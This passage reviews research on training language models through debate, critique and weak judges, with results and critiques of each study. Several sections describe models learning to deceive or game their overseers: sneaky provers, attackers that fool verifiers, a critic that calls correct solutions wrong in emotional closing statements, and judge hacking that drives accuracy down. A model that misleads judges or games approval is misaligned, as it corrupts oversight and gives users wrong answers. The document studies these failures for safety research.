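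The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round while its solutions stayed readable, and contractors with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging them. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover on correctness alone for comparison. It solved more problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors checked them less accurately.

The helpful prover ended up more accurate than the model before training but less accurate than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax". It suggests that training a model to satisfy a weak judge can limit how much its accuracy improves, even when the reward also depends on the right answer. They propose avoiding the shortfall by separating the model's reasoning from the explanation it presents for checking. Kenton and colleagues later did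 this in their debates, using a private chain of thought that neither the judge nor the opponent could read.

Training the model to play the sneaky role may have caused some of the shortfall. The helpful and sneaky provers were the same model with different prompts, and the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning to write wrong solutions interfered with the model's ability to write correct ones.

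Kirchner's team also tested the verifiers by training separate provers to attack them. One kind of attacker was rewarded only for the verifier's score, whether or not its solutions were correct. The team counted this attack as successful once fewer than 20% of the attacker's solutions were correct. Against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute, attacks kept succeeding until the fourth round. Against verifiers with a hundredth, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. So a model trained only for approval can end up giving mostly wrong answers, but a larger judge trained on many deceptive solutions is much harder to fool.

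Kirchner and colleagues point out that these games resemble consultancy more than debate, because the verifier reads one solution at a time and nobody criticises it. The games also need an answer key to train the verifier and reward the prover.

### Distilling a weak critic's advice

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (June 2026) gave the weak model an easier job than labelling or judging answers. The weak model only has to suggest what the strong model might reconsider, such as a missing condition or a special case. They then trained the strong model to answer without the advice as though it had received it.

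In the first experiments, which involved no training, a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of a single answer rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, it rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. In a separate test on 60 competition maths problems, a critic that could solve only 40% of them itself helped a stronger model improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

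To find out whether the content of the critique mattered, Jin and colleagues reused a single critique for up to 16 answers to the same question. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" had done the reverse, wherever such critiques existed. These are the percentages of questions on which at least one of 16 final answers was right:

| Critique the strong model received | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
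|---|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| The worst, for every answer | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| A random one, for every answer | 87.4 | 88.5 |
| A separate one for each answer | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| The best, for every answer | 92.4 | 90.9 |

A bad critique eliminated the gain on the science questions, but on IFEval scores rose 10 points even with the worst critique, so much of the improvement there probably came from having a second attempt. A run in which the strong model revised its answer without a critique would have settled this, but the comparison doesn't include one. The science figures have a different weakness, because on a multiple-choice test a model that changes its answer more often is more likely to pick the right option at least once in 16 tries, even if its typical answer is no better. With a single answer, which is what a user gets, the gain was 1.5 points.

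The training procedure, on-policy critique distillation, starts the same way. The strong model writes several answers to each question, and the weak critic comments on each. Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if the strong model's revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. A frozen copy of the strong model then acts as the teacher. It sees the question *x* and the critique *f*, while the student sees only the question. At each position *t* in the original answer *y*, training reduces the difference between their predictions for the next token (a word or part of one):

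$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions match, so the student learns to continue its answers as it would if it could see the critique. After each pass through the data, the updated model writes new answers and the critic comments on them.

The models were then tested without a critic, so the results are standalone accuracies. In the science experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on 129 GPQA questions with critiques from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. On 121 other questions, its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after the sixth of ten passes, then fell to 39.3% by the last. The gain at the peak is about five questions, and Jin and colleagues identified the peak on the same questions they used to report the gain. But all ten checkpoints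 beat the starting score, averaging 40.5%, so there was probably some real improvement. On IFEval, Phi-4-14B rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended.

The weak critic may have contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Jin and colleagues used the true answers to decide which critiques to keep, so the student received information the critic didn't have. A fair comparison would give another student the same true answers without the critic, or the critic's own labels. The training results include neither comparison, so the filtering may explain most of the improvement.

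### Better labels and training to win

A label stays the same whatever the student does. If a supervisor marks a wrong answer as correct, the student may copy the error, but it has no way to seek out more errors like it. A debater trained to win can seek out the judge's errors, so a rare error can become common. Lang's supervisors only read arguments from debaters that had not been trained against them, and their labels might have been worse if the debaters had been.

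Training a model to win debates might also teach it something that labels can't. Practice at finding faults and anticipating objections could become a habit of checking its own work, as Irving and colleagues hoped in 2018. Jin's student comes closest to this, since it learned to work without a critic's advice. But it learned from critiques that had already led to correct answers, and it never had to defend or attack an answer.

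All three of the later experiments also relied on true answers during training. Lang and colleagues used them to train the supervisors, Kirchner and colleagues to train the verifier and reward the prover, and Jin and colleagues to select critiques. Debate training is meant for tasks where nobody has such answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* again uses debate as a source of labels, this time for rewards.

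Lang's result is evidence that arguments can improve a supervisor's labels enough to make a student trained on them slightly more accurate on its own. But that student had never argued. Arnesen and colleagues did train their debaters to win, but did not report how well they answered alone afterwards. So neither experiment shows whether learning to argue makes a model's own answers better or worse.

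## Debate training rewarded by an answer key, a vote or a checker, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, several teams have trained models on debates and then measured how well the models answer alone. The reward in these experiments comes from an answer key, a vote among the debaters, or an outside tool that checks a critic's claim. The debaters have no judge to persuade, so this isn't debate training in the strict sense.

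Most of these papers also use "debate" in the looser sense of *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. No copy has to defend a side, and they usually end up agreeing.

### Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, wanted a single model that could solve problems alone and also make good use of other models' answers. Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), repeats these steps:

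1. The model writes eight answers to a maths problem, and an answer key gives each one +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The team drops problems where all eight are right or all eight are wrong.
2. A program picks two of the answers as a debate pair. Under "random pairing" it picks any two. Under "frequency-based pairing" it takes one answer with the most common result and one with the second most common, in random order.
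3. The model sees the problem again, with one answer presented as its own and the other as another agent's. The prompt tells it to find where they conflict, criticise the faulty steps, and either defend its answer or admit the mistake and switch. It writes four or eight of these second-round responses, depending on the model.
4. The answer key scores the second round too, and training on both rounds updates the same weights.

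The size of each update depends on how an answer compares with the others to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training strongly reinforces the rare right answers.

Liu and colleagues support the method with a simple model of agents exchanging answers. Let *p* be an agent's belief in the right answer. If the other agents are on average as likely to be right as it is, its expected belief after round *t* is

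$$\mathbb{E}[p_t]=p_{t-1}+\frac{\delta_{t-1}}{S_t}$$

Here *S* is the total weight of the evidence the agent has gathered, and δ measures how far its own criticism of the arguments favours the right answer, beyond what it already believed. If δ is zero, reading other answers does not make the agent more accurate on average. SDRL is meant to make δ positive. But the equation describes answers that an agent revises after reading others, so it is no reason to expect better first answers.

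The first answers improved on average. The baseline was DAPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains on the answer key alone (a form of RLVR). SDRL uses the same algorithm and adds the second round. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers, in percent, with no debate at test time. AMC and AIME are American school competitions, and AIME is harder.

| Model and training | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
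|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, DAPO | 64.5 | 48.5 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 30.8 |
| with SDRL, random pairs | 65.1 | 48.1 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 32.0 |
| with SDRL, frequency-based pairs | 65.5 | 49.9 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, DAPO | 82.9 | 71.9 | 24.8 | 24.9 | 51.1 |
| with SDRL, random pairs | 83.7 | 72.3 | 25.9 | 20.4 | 50.6 |
| with SDRL, frequency-based pairs | 82.2 | 74.2 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 52.4 |
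| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 83.2 | 77.7 | 26.1 | 23.6 | 52.7 |
| with SDRL, random pairs | 83.4 | 78.3 | 30.1 | 27.3 | 54.8 |
| with SDRL, frequency-based pairs | 85.4 | 80.6 | 32.6 | 26.6 | 56.3 |

With frequency-based pairs, the average rose by 1.5, 1.3 and 3.6 points. With random pairs, it was slightly lower, and on the 4B model it fell below the baseline. This may be because the model learns most from real disagreements, and a random pair can contain two answers with the same result.

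The averages count 30 AIME problems as heavily as the 500 in MATH500. The biggest gain in the table, 6.5 points on AIME 2024, is about two more problems solved. On MATH500, frequency-based pairing changed accuracy by +1.0, −0.7 and +2.2 points. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

The maths-trained models were also tested on other subjects, using a majority vote of their direct answers. With frequency-based pairs, average accuracy on four tests rose from 71.9% to 73.6%. Most of the gain came from HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences between two replies, where accuracy rose from 43.7% to 49.5%, still no better than chance. Accuracy rose by less than a point on common-sense questions and fell by half a point on medical questions.

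### Were the extra debate samples matched?

In the main comparison, SDRL could learn from up to 50% more scored answers than DAPO. At each of 200 steps, DAPO trained on eight answers to each of 256 problems, or 2,048 answers. SDRL trained on the same number and then used 128 of the problems for debates, which added as many as 1,024 responses for the larger models. The actual difference was smaller because SDRL discarded debate prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong, and these became more common as training went on.

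In one comparison, on the 4B model, Liu and colleagues gave SDRL a smaller training budget than DAPO. They stopped SDRL after 125 steps, when it had produced at most 384,000 scored responses to DAPO's 409,600. After five copies debated for one round, SDRL was still more accurate, at 55.8% to 52.9%. But before any debate, a majority vote of the five direct answers was right 51.8% of the time for SDRL and 52.8% for DAPO.

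Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains come from debate data and not from more computation. That is reasonable for accuracy after a debate. For direct answers, the advantage disappeared once the budgets were close, so the gain in the main results may reflect more training. However, the shortened run included only 125 steps of practice on first answers instead of 200 and lost only one point, so the debate practice may have made up for some of the missing steps. A single run on one model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the 8B model, which gained the most, wasn't tested this way.

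### MADA-RL and the critics nobody tested alone

In *MADA-RL*, Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) split the work between copies of a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three "generators" learned to solve maths problems by themselves. Three "critics" then learned to give a better answer after reading the generators' answers. For each copy, the researchers trained only a small set of add-on weights.

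The answer key rewarded both groups, with a small bonus or penalty for length. To encourage critics to correct mistakes and not just repeat a right answer, Pulici and colleagues subtracted the generators' accuracy on the same question:

$$A_{\text{critic}}=2\,(\text{correct}-\text{share of generators correct})+\text{length term}$$

If one generator in three is right, a right answer earns the critic +1.33 and a wrong one −0.67, before the length term. If all three are wrong, a right answer earns +2. But on any given question, a right answer scores two points more than a wrong one, whatever the generators did. In theory, then, the subtraction should affect only how noisy the critic's learning is, not what it learns on average. The experiment gives little reason to doubt this, since removing the subtraction lowered the system's accuracy from 41.9% to 41.1%, a difference that was not statistically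 significant.

Across five maths benchmarks, the full system scored 41.9%, while untrained copies in the same roles scored 39.9%. Without debate, the trained generators scored 36.7% and the untrained model 36.1%. The generators had trained without any debate, so this small difference does not show that debate training improves standalone accuracy. Only the critics had learned from other models' arguments, and Pulici and colleagues do not report how well the critics answer alone.

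The system also needs six model calls and about 34,000 tokens per question. Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare it with voting or a strong single model given the same computation. They suggest that distilling the debate into one model could reduce the computation needed. Testing that model would also show how accurately it answers alone, which is the missing figure.

### A critic whose claims a tool can check

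*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic, uses an adversarial game, which is closer to debate in the original sense. One model, the generator, writes a text such as an eight-sentence biography. A second model, the critic, names the claim most likely to be false. An external validator confirms that the claim appears in the text and then checks it against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0, and the rewards are reversed if it is true.

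The game is a way of avoiding a long list of checks. A text *a* is free of errors only if its weakest claim is true, so with *R* = 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one,

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{every claim in } a \text{ is true}]=\min_{c} R(a,c)$$

If a critic always found the weakest claim, checking that claim would be as informative as checking all of them, but critics have to learn to find it. In one biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the generator wrote that she was the first woman to lead a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the description of her as a prominent scholar based in the United States, but after training it objected that the prayer took place in a church hall, not a mosque.

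Here are the results for Qwen3-8B on eight-sentence biographies of 50 people. The generator wrote the biographies alone, so the scores measure its own factual accuracy. FactScore is the share of claims that are true.

| Training method | True claims per text | False claims per text | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
| Learned reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
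| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC did slightly better than checking every claim, with about a sixth of the checks. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, where Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times, RLAC averaged 0.831 and checking every claim averaged 0.793. FactScore's checking tool also supplied the training reward, so if it wrongly accepts some kinds of claim, the generator could learn to write them and still score well on the test.

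Wu and colleagues ran two controls on the 4B model. In the first, they replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, and FactScore fell to 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619. In the second, they used the real verdicts but did not train the critic. The generator scored 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 it reached with a trained critic, but it did so by making fewer claims. Its texts contained 17.8 true claims on average, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training.

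The method also worked for programming, where the critic proposes a test case and the validator runs it on the generator's program and on a reference solution. The average score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct across several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning on existing test cases used about eleven times as many problems and reached 55.9.

### Rewarding agreement

Some methods use a vote instead of an answer key or checker. They let copies of a model debate, treat the answer most of them settle on as correct, and train the model to give it.

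*DEBATE, TRAIN, EVOLVE* (Srivastava, Bi and colleagues, 2025) had agents debate for up to five rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. It then rewarded a single model mainly for matching the debate's final answer, with smaller rewards for format and brevity. After one round of training, all six models tested did better on their own on GSM-Plus, a harder version of the grade-school maths set GSM8K. The gains ranged from 6.1 to 13.9 points and averaged 8.9. The trained models also beat three-agent debates among untrained models, by an average of 2.4 points.

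Other results were more mixed. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B lost almost a point on a set of science questions. A second round of training helped little and often made the models worse.

It is also unclear how much the debating contributed. Srivastava and colleagues compared their trained models with the original model and with untrained debates, but not with a model trained on a simple vote among independent answers. Training that included questions on which the agents agreed at once, without debate, raised accuracy by 4.4 points over training only on debated questions. The added questions also made the training set larger, so this isn't a clean test, but it shows that agreement was a useful signal even without debate.

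Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, used a similar method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Three copies answer, read each other's reasoning and answer again. The most successful versions then train the model to prefer reasoning that led to the majority's answer over reasoning that led elsewhere. These are the accuracies of single answers before and after one such version, which used DPO:

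| Model | MATH | GSM8K | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B | 7.7 → 23.5 | 23.0 → 43.9 | 5.0 → 20.9 |
| Llama-3B | 27.9 → 40.7 | 57.3 → 65.0 | 23.9 → 45.0 |
| Phi-4B | 34.6 → 34.6 | 67.3 → 76.9 | 34.9 → 33.9 |
| Llama-8B | 22.9 → 46.0 | 57.9 → 77.4 | 29.7 → 51.2 |

Some of these gains probably don't reflect better maths. Samanta and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens and compressed the models to save memory, so a model could score higher just by learning to finish within the limit. Qwen-2B started at 5% on MathQA, where guessing among the five options would give about 20%. But the team reports that improvements persist without the token limit or the compression. They also argue that agreement after a debate is a better training signal than a single round of voting.

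All such methods can reward a mistake when the majority is wrong. In the earlier example of eight answers, two of them right, the answer key gave each right answer an advantage of +1.73. If the other six answers make the same mistake and the agents' debate settles on it, each right answer gets −1.73 and each wrong one +0.58. Training then makes the mistake more common, and the next debate is even more likely to end in it. Accuracy can still rise overall, because the majority is right on most questions. But the model becomes more consistent whether the majority is right or wrong, so its growing agreement with itself can't be used to identify which answers are getting worse.

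Debate is supposed to catch such mistakes before the vote, but it can spread them when agents give in too easily. The 2023 paper on multi-agent debate described its agents as relatively "agreeable". Srivastava and colleagues found agents abandoning correct answers to copy a confident wrong one, which happened 28% of the time in debates among three copies of a 1.5B model. A prompt that required agents to name specific flaws roughly halved the average rate on GSM-Plus. The team traced Qwen-2.5-7B's loss on GSM8K to training examples that relied too much on shortcuts, which hurt it on easier questions. The vote seems to have rewarded a bad habit that the agents shared.

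### When the reward already contains the truth

A developer who wants to use debate for oversight needs to know whether a judge's verdicts stay accurate while the debaters learn to influence them. SDRL doesn't test this. The model is given rival arguments before the second round, but the answer key alone decides the reward, so even a well-argued wrong answer gets −1. A higher reward therefore always means higher accuracy on the training questions. When a judge sets the reward, that is true only while the judge can still tell good arguments from misleading ones. MADA-RL doesn't test this either, because its rewards also come from an answer key.

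In RLAC's control with random verdicts, the generator and critic played the same game but the biographies got no better, which shows how much truthful rewards can matter. RLAC is still more relevant to oversight than SDRL, because its validator checks only the claim that the critic selects. Irving and colleagues similarly hoped that a judge could settle one disputed point without examining everything. But RLAC's validator looks the claim up in Wikipedia, so a clever argument from the critic can't cause a wrong verdict, whereas it might persuade a weak judge.

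Consensus methods work without an answer key, but also without an overseer. If every copy of a model shares a false belief or a reason to mislead its developers, a vote among the copies will confirm the false or misleading answer.

These experiments are better evidence on whether debating interferes with answering. Irving and colleagues worried that it might, and Kirchner and colleagues suspected a similar interference in their prover. SDRL trained the same weights to answer alone and to weigh two rival answers. With frequency-based pairs, average standalone accuracy rose for all three models, and even on the reduced budget the vote of direct answers was only a point lower than the baseline's. So practice at weighing rival arguments need not harm a model's own answers, and may improve them. But SDRL instructs the model to concede when the other answer is right, and uses the answer key to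 reward it for doing so. A model rewarded for winning has no such incentive, so its own answers might suffer.

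## Training with freely chosen answers and a weak judge: the first runs of 2026

In 2026, a team at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, trained debaters that chose their own answers, so training could change what the model answers as well as how it argues. When a proposer tries the same problem eight times, some attempts may reach the right answer and others a wrong one. If the judge tends to accept the right ones, training makes them more likely. The New York University experiments could not change the model's answers in this way, because both speeches in every training pair defended the same answer.

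The proposer's answers became more accurate in every run the team published, even while the critic was learning to fool the judge.

### One proposal and one critic

In the main runs, only the proposer wrote a solution. The critic argued that it was wrong, and the judge decided whether it was valid. The team chose this setup over the most obvious one, in which both debaters write a solution and argue over which is better, because the two solutions were often essentially the same. The debaters then either agreed or argued about details that didn't matter.

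This set-up guarantees a disagreement, but only the proposer can choose its position freely. The critic has to attack whatever the proposer writes, so when the solution is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge. Irving and colleagues, by contrast, had designed their game so that no debater would be forced to lie.

The team hopes eventually to train models that do alignment research, where a proposal might be the design of an experiment. It started with maths because the answers are easy to check. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, an open model with 30 billion parameters. In one set of runs the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and in another it was the same Qwen model as the debaters. With each judge, the team compared consultancy, RLVR and two lengths of debate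 as training methods. In a two-turn debate, the judge reads the proposal and one critique. In a four-turn debate, the proposer also writes a rebuttal, and the critic replies to it.

At each training step, the model debated 64 problems eight times each, for a total of 512 debates. The team limited every piece of writing to 768 tokens, including each debater's private reasoning before its first turn. A run of 100 steps cost about $250. The team used the answer key to measure accuracy in all the runs, but used it for training only with RLVR.

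### Better answers and worse verdicts

The team expected RLVR to do best and consultancy worst, with debate in between. With the weak judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose in all four runs, and both debate runs finished between consultancy and RLVR, as expected.

With the Qwen judge, accuracy also rose, but the four runs were too close together to rank. This judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly before training started, so a critic had little to add. The team now thinks developers may well use their most capable models as judges. If so, debate can only show its value on problems those models find hard to judge.

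Meanwhile, the weak judge's accuracy in the four-turn debates fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge changed in the same way, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeatedly insisting that it was incomplete or failed to prove its result. In the four-turn debates, the critic often began by agreeing that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its closing statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge seemed unable to resist these attacks.

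The team blames two features of the game. The critic is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution, even if it is correct, and the critic always speaks last. The incentive to mislead probably grows as the proposer improves. If nine solutions in ten are right and the judge is accurate, a critic that exposes only real errors can win at most one debate in ten, so to win more often it has to get correct solutions rejected.

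One possible remedy is to penalise the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is unfounded. Another is to have both debaters write their closing statements at the same time. The team doesn't know whether these changes would make the game robust or just push the critic towards subtler tricks.

Changing the judge might also help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of seven model judges that discussed a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of different models with different assigned personas. In panels of identical judges, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, though this could be chance. The debaters were untrained, so it is not known how well a mixed panel would resist a critic trained to persuade it.

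In self-play the same model learns to be both proposer and critic, so the critic's behaviour could matter even to a developer who keeps only the proposer's first answer. The model that got better at solving problems also learned, as critic, to praise a correct solution and then call it wrong. We can't tell from the rise in maths accuracy whether the model does this only as critic. The team would have preferred to measure truthfulness or honesty directly, but found them harder to define and left them for later work.

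### Why accuracy can rise as the judge gets worse

To turn the judge's verdicts into updates, the team's algorithm, like SDRL, subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts at a problem from each attempt's reward. An attempt that did better than the others therefore becomes more likely, even if all eight did badly.

Suppose the judge accepts right answers with probability *a*ᵣ and wrong answers with probability *a*𝓌, and a share *p* of the attempts are right. The average reward is then *p a*ᵣ + (1 − *p*) *a*𝓌. Subtracting it gives the average advantage of each kind of answer:

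$$A_{\text{right}}=(1-p)\,(a_r-a_w),\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-p\,(a_r-a_w)$$

Both depend on the difference between the two acceptance rates, not on how high the rates are. If the critic's attacks lower both rates by the same amount, the proposer's average training signal does not change.

Here is an example with made-up acceptance rates, in which six of the eight attempts are right:

| | Lenient judge | Harsh judge |
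|---|---|---|
| Accepts right answers | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Accepts wrong answers | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average reward | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Average advantage of a right answer | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Judge accuracy | 75% | 45% |

The harsh judge is wrong more than half the time, yet on average the proposer learns exactly as much from it as from the lenient judge. The harsh judge's accuracy is low because most of the solutions are correct and it rejects most of them. If only two of the eight attempts were correct, the harsh judge would be right 75% of the time and the lenient one 45%.

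This would explain the MATS result, provided the weak judge kept accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. The team's explanation is similar but less specific. They suggest that a proposer has an incentive to give its best solution even if it expects to be rejected.

Some algorithms also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, as SDRL's does. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out what this changes for GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind. If *q* is the share of all attempts that the judge accepts, the difference between the average advantages of right and wrong answers is

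$$\frac{a_r-a_w}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

This comes to 0.56 for the lenient judge in the table and 0.46 for the harsh judge. A harsher judge would therefore slow this proposer's learning by about a fifth, but the proposer would still learn in the right direction. The MATS runs only subtracted the average, so this correction doesn't apply to them.

A drop in the judge's accuracy therefore does not by itself show that training has gone wrong. A developer who has a small set of problems with known answers could instead track both acceptance rates and the gap between them.

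### When the signal fails

The gap can close because the judge rejects almost everything. If the judge accepts right answers only 5% of the time, the gap can't be larger than 0.05. At that rate, even when all eight attempts at a problem are right, the judge will reject all of them about two times in three. All eight then receive the same reward, and the proposer learns nothing from that problem. In preliminary experiments at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed when they put no limit on the length of the critic's visible text.

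If the judge comes to accept wrong answers more often than right ones, the gap becomes negative. *Rate or Fate?* points out that training then makes wrong answers more common.

The proposer can also close the gap by learning to give more convincing wrong answers. The formula uses a single acceptance rate for all wrong answers, but some are more convincing than others. Comparing attempts within a group rewards a convincing wrong answer over an unconvincing one, just as it rewards a right answer over a wrong one. As training makes convincing wrong answers more common, the judge accepts a larger share of wrong answers.

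This happened repeatedly in the experiments in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), which had no critic and so resemble consultancy. Wang trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school maths problems, using GRPO with groups of eight attempts and a frozen judge. None of the 12 combinations of model and judge raised held-out accuracy by more than four percentage points on average, and several lowered it a great deal. In the run that paired the smaller model with a judge of 1.5 billion parameters, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 68% to nearly 100% while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%.

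At first, the judges would have scored a right solution above a wrong one between 68% and 89% of the time. But late in training, even the best judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, and the others accepted at least three quarters. The best judge accepted one solution in which the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

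Wang also trained both models with rewards from the answer key. The larger model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge seems to have limited that model's improvement. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with the answer key, so the judge can't be the only reason it didn't improve.

When the MATS team replaced Llama with Qwen as the judge, the new judge was more capable and also matched the debaters, so the comparison can't show which change mattered. Wang tried to separate the two effects and found that judges better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less in the end. Within a model family, larger judges were also fooled less. However, 12 combinations were too few to rule out an effect of the capability gap between judge and model.

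Another of Wang's findings complicates the MATS result. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so its answers to the same question can vary. It can also answer "greedily", always picking the most likely one. After 50 steps of training with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger model's randomly sampled answers were 23 points more accurate, but its greedy answers had improved by only 3.5 points, which could be chance. Training had mostly made the model give its most likely answer more consistently.

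Some of the improvement in the MATS runs could be of this kind. A user who gets a sampled answer would still benefit, but the model wouldn't have learned to solve problems that its best guess used to get wrong. Comparing greedy answers before and after training would show how much of the gain was new skill. Wang's models were far smaller than the MATS debaters, so the proportion could be very different in the MATS runs.

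### How far to trust the comparison

The MATS team calls its results preliminary and makes no claim about which training method is best. Each published curve comes from a single random seed, so the ranking of the runs could be partly luck, though the team says its other experiments were consistent with that ranking.

The prompts may also have favored debate. Before training, the team ran debates with untrained models and adjusted the prompts until the proposer's reward matched the accuracy of its answers well. The team did more of this tuning for debate than for consultancy, so debate may have started training with a larger gap between the acceptance rates for reasons unrelated to the critic. The team also did little to improve the prompts for the Llama judge, which might have done better without a critic if its prompts had been improved.

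The debaters' instructions also included a note about seeking the truth, and the team has not tested training without it. The team suspects that the effects of prompts fade over long training, when the rewards and the order of turns matter more. But these runs lasted only about 100 steps, so the note may have contributed to the gains.

The runs also lacked a comparison with a fixed critic, which attacks solutions but is not trained. The advantage over consultancy could therefore come only from showing the judge a critique. Training the critic may have added nothing, or made things worse, because it taught the critic to attack correct solutions.

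Kenton and colleagues object that MATH was too easy for Qwen, which could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions before training. They think this is why the MATS team had to limit the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the model artificially weak.

If they are right, some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to fit its solutions into 768 tokens. The same may have happened in the consensus experiments, which had a 256-token limit. A user who lets the model reason for longer might see a much smaller gain. But all four kinds of training used the same problems and the same model, so the limit doesn't easily explain why debate beat consultancy with the weak judge.

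The team has since moved to cheaper training methods and begun trying other datasets, as well as debates between two proposals. It does not seem to have published a full paper. In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* still cited the original progress update for these results.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

The idea of giving the debaters unequal roles came partly from prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. The protocol is meant to stop a dishonest debater from hiding a false step inside a long argument. The prover makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses the claim whose probability seems most wrong and breaks that down further, until they reach a claim simple enough to check directly.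 The estimator only has to give probabilities that are right on average, even if it can't find the hidden flaw. If it does this, the prover should gain reward for making true claims and lose reward for making false ones.

This guarantee holds only if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not overturn the main claim, and if a true claim can be broken into parts that someone can check. The estimator must also respond to the prover's strategy about as well as possible. The safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues relies on training that can meet such theoretical conditions.

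Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tried to train the two roles. They used the QuALITY reading questions and started with a Llama model of only one billion parameters, with separate copies as prover and estimator. Larger commercial models checked the final claims by majority vote. If the estimator gave a claim probability *p* and the claim's true value was *y* (1 for true, 0 for false), its penalty was

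$$(y-p)^2$$

The estimator was graded by Brier score, on which always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. It trained in every round, for up to 100 rounds. The prover trained with GRPO in every fifth round and received a higher reward when it exposed a poor estimate or when the breakdown led to a correct final answer.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy wavered around 60% with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly below zero. In a transcript from a three-billion-parameter version, the estimator rated every claim near 0.5, although it could read the whole passage. The prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. An eight-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds, and its prover's average reward stayed close to zero.

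Guan and Hou conclude that the theory's assumptions did not hold in practice. The estimator's probabilities did not become reliable, the breakdowns were not coherent, and the prover did not learn to respond to the estimator. Even the checks on the final claims were noisy. They argue that the problem is structural, and that a game which favours honesty between ideal players may give real models no workable way to learn to play it well.

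Their results may have a simpler explanation, because the prover's behaviour stayed almost the same as the untrained model's throughout. This isn't surprising after at most 20 updates in the main run. Guan and Hou write in the abstract that the agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that has barely changed can't have learned much, honest or dishonest. They list small models, short debates and noisy rewards among the likely causes. The study is therefore good evidence that the protocol is hard to train on a small budget, but weak evidence about how a capable prover would behave.

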